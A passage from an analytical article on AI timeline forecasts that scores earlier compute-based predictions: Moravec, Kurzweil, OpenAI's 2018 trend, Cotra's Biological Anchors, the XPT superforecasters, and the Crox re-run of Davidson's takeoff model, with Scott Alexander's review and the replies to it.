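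- Does "compute" mean yearly sales or the installed stock? If spending stopped growing in the worked example, the computing power sold would grow 1.5x in the next year. The stock would still grow 1.9x, because buyers would be adding a large year of sales to a small base. A laboratory that trains on its whole stock would feel the slowdown gradually.

- What happens to profit margins when spending changes? Holding them fixed in a slump makes the slump look worse. The 1.58x fall in data-centre costs from cheaper memory and a lower Nvidia margin, calculated earlier, would bring the flat-spending date forward by about three months if algorithms are unaffected and eleven if they follow compute.

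- Which inputs did the forecaster treat as independent? The answer should cover sources as well as inputs. Epoch AI's median of 80 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2028 is close to Kumar and Manning's 81 by the end of that year, but both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

- What has to stay true for the forecast to apply? METR's Thomas Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. His description of a wall includes growth in compute and human labour slowing around 2030. A reader who expects spending to level off by then can accept his model and still reject the date.

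## How past forecasts turned out

A compute-based forecast can have accurate inputs and a wrong conclusion, or the reverse, so the two need separate scores.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil both estimated the brain's computing speed, projected when machines would match it, and based their dates for human-level AI on that projection. In 1988 Moravec put the brain at about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2030. The hardware came early, with the fastest supercomputer passing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and $1,000 buying about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of an H100 at 2025 prices. But human-level AI did not arrive in 2010, the year Moravec had first predicted. In 1999 he had already moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

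Kurzweil overestimated how much computing power $1,000 would buy. Around 2000 he expected it to buy roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020, but in late 2025 the same money, adjusted for inflation, bought less than a hundredth of that on 16-bit numbers. Yet his date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at virtually all cognitive work, was the late 2020s, which is still possible. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave a similar date at about the same time.

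AI Futures thinks Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg have a surprisingly good record compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. That is fair, but it leaves out that people tend to remember the old forecasts that still look good. If Kurzweil's date proves right, it won't be because of his hardware forecast, since neither he nor Moravec counted the computation needed to train a system that matches people.

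### OpenAI's 2018 trend

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing roughly 10x a year, doubling every 3.5 months (later corrected to 3.4). If chips improve 1.4x a year, the cost of such runs has to grow about 7.1x a year to sustain that trend. GPT-3 cost roughly $4.6 million in 2020, so at that rate the largest run would have cost about $85 billion in 2025 and would cost more than the world's output in 2029. Soon after OpenAI's post, the researcher Ryan Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. In 2022 CSET added the argument about diminishing returns described earlier.

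Those who expected training compute to grow more slowly than OpenAI's trend were right about the rate. Later analyses with more data put the doubling time at about six months (Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training runs grew about 4.2x a year. At OpenAI's rate, a run in mid-2025 would have used about 90 times as much compute as Grok 4. OpenAI's trend was also steep partly because one of its last data points happened to be an outlier, AlphaGo Zero.

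But rapid scaling continued, and anyone who took the cost argument to mean it was nearly over was wrong. The cost of the largest run rose about 85-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4.5. Showing that a growth rate can't last doesn't establish what rate will follow, and the rate that did follow, 4x a year, was enough to transform the industry.

### Cotra and the superforecasters

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report is the most useful forecast to score because she published every input. *Biological Anchors* says that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety work, asked her for the report and described it as informal. Two years later, 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and 89 experts on catastrophic risks took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which included similar questions. About thirty superforecasters answered each question that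 corresponded to one of Cotra's inputs. The table converts both sets of answers to growth factors and compares them with the estimates used in earlier sections and one from 2023.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | About $390 million (GPT-4.5) |
| Yearly growth in that cost afterwards | 1.4x until 2040 | 1.09x | 3.5x |
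| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (as revised in 2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2023 |
| Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.4–1.5x |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | 1.2–1.4x | 1.5x | About 3x |

Cotra overestimated the cost of the largest run in 2025 by a factor of two to three, and her conservative figure of $300 million was closer. Her growth rate was better than her level. She expected $20 million by the end of 2020 and $1 billion in 2025, which is 2.2x a year. The actual costs of GPT-3 and GPT-4.5 imply about 2.6x. (She also thought that secret runs might cost two to eight times as much as published ones, which would make a fair comparison harder.)

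Ajeya Cotra's original figure for FLOP per dollar was much too low. In 2022 she raised it for three reasons. Nvidia's A100 was two to three times as powerful as the chip she had used, big companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices she had assumed, and utilisation had risen from a third to about half. Together these corrections raised the figure 6 to 13 times. If effective compute grows 3.6x a year, an error of that size moves the forecast by only one and a half to two years.

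The superforecasters did worse at forecasting costs. GPT-4 had probably cost about $50 million in 2022, so their forecast of $35 million for 2024 was out of date before the tournament ended, although OpenAI hadn't published the figure. Many of them multiplied current costs by a modest factor. At their growth rate, spending wouldn't have reached GPT-4.5's $390 million until about 2053. Their chip price forecasts look less bad given that the tournament asked about retail prices, while Cotra was estimating what large buyers pay. Some forecasters also relied on outdated data, though.

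Their forecast for algorithms was closer than Cotra's, but it covered only the compute needed to match AlexNet at classifying images, and only up to 2030.

Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and kept her estimates of how much compute a transformative system needs. The chance that this compute would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to around 2090. Even the most aggressive inputs gave only a 32% chance by 2050. The low forecasts of spending growth accounted for more of the difference than any other input.

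When asked directly, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model with their own inputs gives about 35%. They also gave it a 3% chance by 2100, using the same threshold for economic growth. These forecasts are inconsistent, because an event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070. The experts made the same mistake, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. The tournament's conclusions therefore deserve little weight as a check on Cotra's.

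### Why Cotra's date was so late

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes the error in Cotra's forecast mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. He finds that her estimates of spending and FLOP per dollar were close, but that algorithms improved about 3x a year rather than the 1.3x she forecast. By his figures, effective compute grew 10.7x a year instead of the expected 3.6x, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years.

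He also says Cotra left out the growing length of training runs. That seems wrong in her case, because she forecast the cost of the compute used in a run, and a longer run uses more compute.

Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on the algorithmic estimate than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a 1.7x efficiency gain per year. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a benchmark but can improve a transformative system only by working on substitutes for it, and that such a system may need progress on vision, language and movement at once.

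Alexander argues that AlexNet's level of performance was an easy target with few savings left to find, while the frontier offered many more. This can't explain the whole gap between 1.3x and 3x, because Cotra's own adjustment from 1.7x to 1.3x accounts for about three tenths of it on a logarithmic scale. Erdil and Besiroglu later studied image recognition too, and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, an improvement of 2.5x a year. The difference between 1.7x and 2.5x accounts for nearly half of the gap. The remaining fifth is the difference between 2.5x for image recognition and the 3x now commonly used for language models.

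Alexander says effective compute in the model has to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude from 2020. In a rough reconstruction, spending grows 2.2x a year until 2025 and 1.4x a year afterwards, FLOP per dollar grows 1.32x a year, and algorithms improve 1.3x a year. At these rates, effective compute reaches the required level in 2049, close to Cotra's published median. The table changes one or two inputs at a time to show how much each mattered.

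| Change to Cotra's inputs | Date reached |
|---|---|
| None | 2049 |
| Algorithms improve 1.7x a year, as Hernandez and Brown measured | 2042 |
| Spending keeps growing 2.2x a year after 2025 | 2041 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year | 2035 |
| Algorithms improve 3x and spending keeps growing 2.2x | 2033 |

Algorithms do matter most, as Alexander thinks. But the date also depended on a slowdown in spending from 2025, which his comparison of growth so far doesn't capture and which has not yet appeared in the cost of training runs. This part of Cotra's spending forecast has barely begun to be tested. The slowdown could still come, and the OpenAI projection that Whitfill and colleagues used has growth falling from about 2028. (The reconstruction also ignores the limit of 1% of national output that Cotra put on spending, so its later dates are somewhat too early.)

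### The re-run of Davidson's model

In 2025 John Crox updated Tom Davidson's model, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it, and moved its forecast for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030. Crox's breakdown shows that Epoch AI's growth figures account for only about half of the change, although Alexander attributes the new date to them.

| Version of the model | Full automation |
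|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The 2030 date is the average over a range of scenarios, some of which add a slowdown in compute or a higher requirement.

Crox puts growth in effective compute at about 12x a year, compared with 2.5x in Davidson's settings, whereas Alexander gives 10.7x and 3.6x. The 12x and 10.7x figures differ because Crox multiplied Epoch AI's overall growth rate for training compute, 4–5x a year, by 3x for algorithms, while Alexander multiplied separate components. His 3.6x for compute matches Epoch AI's breakdown into more chips (1.69x), better chips (1.41x) and longer runs (1.53x).

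The lower figures differ because they belong to different forecasts. Davidson's settings have training compute growing about 1.9x a year, before small improvements in chips, and algorithms improving a little over 1.2x a year, for a total of roughly 2.5x. Cotra's inputs up to 2025 give about 3.75x. Alexander applies 3.6x to both forecasts, which suits Cotra's but is too high for Davidson's. Over five years, the difference between 12x and 2.5x compounds to a factor of about 2,500, rather than 230. Crox's summary that AI was scaling "5 times faster" is a ratio of growth factors. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, growth was 2.7 times as fast.

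Davidson's model calculates algorithmic progress from research effort, so Crox couldn't enter 3x a year directly. He set research effort to grow 2.4x a year and kept Davidson's assumption that each doubling of effort brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Efficiency then grows by 2.4^1.25, or about 3x a year.

The other change is harder to defend. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a range of 1–10%, based partly on a METR test in which the models matched human researchers given about four hours per task. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1% of them. Counting up from 2.5%, Crox lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

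The starting percentage has little effect on this result, since 1% would give 5 × 10³². The size of the gap matters more, and nobody has measured it. When Crox widened the gap to eight orders of magnitude for a conservative scenario, the requirement rose to 10³⁵.

Some of the re-run's own predictions can already be checked. Crox expected the revenue of frontier companies to rise 3–10x in 2025, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled. He expected the data centres that train the leading models of 2027 to cost about $10 billion. But the first gigawatt sites were running in 2026, and at current prices a single one costs several times that. Crox has since agreed that his figure was probably too low.

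AI capability has advanced more slowly than in his fastest scenario, which had AI automating all tasks by the end of 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real work from its own staff, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### What the later data cannot score

The 3x figure for algorithmic progress is an estimate, so Cotra's error could be smaller or larger than Alexander's factor of 230. If the rate is 2.1x a year, as Gundlach and colleagues measured, and the rest of Alexander's comparison is unchanged, the error over five years is a factor of about 40. If the rate is 6x, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the error is a factor of nearly 8,000. Cotra's 1.3x is lower than all three estimates.

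Some of the disagreement comes from how gains are divided between compute and algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep chips busy as the chips get faster and developers spread training over more of them. If utilisation stays the same, the usual accounting credits all the gain to compute and none to that work. Two researchers can therefore score a forecast of algorithmic progress differently even when they agree on how much the models improved. It is fairer to score Cotra's total for effective compute than the split, though measuring the total also depends on the contested estimate of algorithmic progress.

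Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows the right date. Alexander calls Cotra's conclusion twenty years too late by comparing it with what informed people expect now, but those people disagree with each other. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition of AGI, and a combination of prediction markets that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. If AGI arrives in 2050, Cotra's date will have been right even though her main input was wrong.

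The compute requirement can't be scored yet either, and it may matter more than algorithms. A commenter on the tournament results argued that replacing only Cotra's distribution of requirements with a more reasonable one would give a median of about 2030. Crox's results support this view: lowering the requirement moved Davidson's date by eight years, while faster growth moved it by five to six. The "one wrong parameter" explanation of Cotra's forecast works only if her compute requirement was roughly right.

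Alexander thinks it was. He argues that her highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model that needs hours to days of experience per training example, barely changes the result. He admits this could be luck. He also takes METR's time horizons as evidence against the version that needs only seconds, because models passed that length long ago without becoming transformative. But that evidence doesn't settle the question, because METR measures how long a task takes a person and Cotra's horizon measures the experience a model needs per example, though the two may be related.

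### Yudkowsky, Nostalgebraist and the reply to Alexander

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected Cotra's whole method. He did not believe that people could learn much about how much computation a machine needs from how much the brain or evolution used. He also thought AI would come before the 2050s, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find better methods that made the calculation irrelevant.

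Alexander replies that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no such break has occurred. He counts only two changes in trend. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, a change Cotra's data already included, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models. He considers the second change too small to explain the error in her date. But he accepts Yudkowsky's argument for expecting AI before 2050, because the first of the two possibilities seems to be coming true.

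Someone objected in a reply on the forum LessWrong that the change in 2024 was exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier GPT generation used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Progress continued because reasoning models also use compute on each answer, which Cotra's model did not account for. One commenter answered that reasoning gave the field about two years of progress almost for free, but can't replace larger training runs for long because on hard tasks it soon costs more than hiring a person.

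The commenter's point implies a limit on how much reasoning can add in future, but the reply is right about the past. A forecaster who had known GPT-5's training compute in advance would have underestimated GPT-5. This doesn't vindicate Yudkowsky's broader claim, because reasoning models still depend on large-scale pretraining and still improve with better hardware and more spending. The change looks more like a reason to add a term to Cotra's formula than to discard it.

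The reply's other objection is to relying on averaging to cancel errors. If an estimate multiplies five numbers and each is wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five (2^√5 = 4.7). Rough estimates often work for this reason, but the argument requires every number to have some connection to the truth. Most of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, and according to the reply, there is no reason why their nervous systems should bear on how hard intelligence is to build. An absurdly high anchor and an absurdly low one may balance, but the same way of thinking also produced the anchors in between. Alexander has shown that the extreme anchors had little effect on the median, but this doesn't resolve the doubt about the others.

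The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was mostly a complicated way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If chips keep improving, any requirement eventually becomes affordable, even one based on the whole of evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that it was useful to work out what followed from this one. The forecast depended only partly on chip progress. In the reconstruction above, stopping all progress in FLOP per dollar from 2020 delays the date by at least 13 years, about as much as the correction to algorithms brings it forward.

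Nostalgebraist also noted in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress came largely from one paper about image classifiers. Alexander now thinks this was the more important point.

A reader of Alexander's review raised the possibility that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date again looked reasonable. The reader pointed out that she moved her median to 2040 in 2022 mainly after further thought and discussion, which suggests that the model could have given a different answer all along. Alexander answered that she had little freedom because only one suitable study of algorithms existed in 2020, and that even rounding its rate up would have left the date far too late. The reconstruction partly contradicts him, because using the study's rate as published moves the date from 2049 to 2042. Her judgement about one paper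 therefore changed the date by seven years, which left room for social pressure to affect the forecast but isn't evidence that it did.

### Input models against straight lines

Nobody could have drawn METR's trend line in 2020, because the measure didn't exist yet. Forecasters can now either model inputs or extend the line, and the history of semiconductors gives some reason to prefer extending it.

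A commenter on the AI Futures model argued that a forecaster in 1990 who modelled chip progress from investment would have done badly. He plotted the progress behind Moore's law up to 2010 against the industry's yearly revenue and investment, and found a poor fit. Cumulative investment fitted better, and the calendar year fitted slightly better still. He had an AI model produce the plots and published no full analysis, so the evidence is suggestive at best. It agrees with the study of 62 technologies described earlier, in which Moore's law predicted costs almost as well as Wright's law.

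One of the AI Futures forecasters asked why moderate changes in investment wouldn't at least bend a trend that large changes would break, and guessed that many influences push in opposite directions. For example, ideas get harder to find, while better computers help engineers design better chips. If no influence is very large, they would roughly cancel and the trend line would stay straight. Another participant doubted the comparison between chip costs and AI time horizons. Chips get cheaper to make as the industry gains experience, but a model's time horizon depends on the compute that went into that model, so for AI the amount of compute may be a better guide than the date.

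The same history also provides an argument for input models. The commenter stopped the fit at 2010 because the original Moore's law ended around then, and he thought cumulative investment would have predicted the following years better than the calendar. Extending a straight line cannot show when the trend will change or end. AI Futures notes that frontier AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion and growing 4.1x a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if the trend continued. It gives this calculation some weight but points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

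No published study appears to have scored the two methods on the same question, but the figures in earlier sections allow a rough comparison for the recent acceleration. The input models in the table assume that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues found for 2018–2025.

| Method | Growth in the time horizon over one year |
|---|---|
| Straight line through 2019–2025 | 3.6x |
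| Input model using worldwide chip sales | 1.8x |
| Input model using OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 | 2.5x |
| Input model using OpenAI's total compute in 2025 | 4.5x |
| Observed rate from 2023 on | 6.9x |

Every method underestimated growth. The straight line did better than two of the input models and worse than the third, so the choice of compute measure mattered more than the choice between a line and a model. All of these forecasts were reconstructed with hindsight. A forecaster using an input model in 2023 would also have had to predict OpenAI's compute, which adds a source of error that the line avoids.

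The superforecasters show how large that error can be. Their answers on spending and chip prices imply that training compute would grow only about 1.3x a year. In the same proportional model, the time horizon would double every 2.75 years, but from 2023 on it doubled about every four months.
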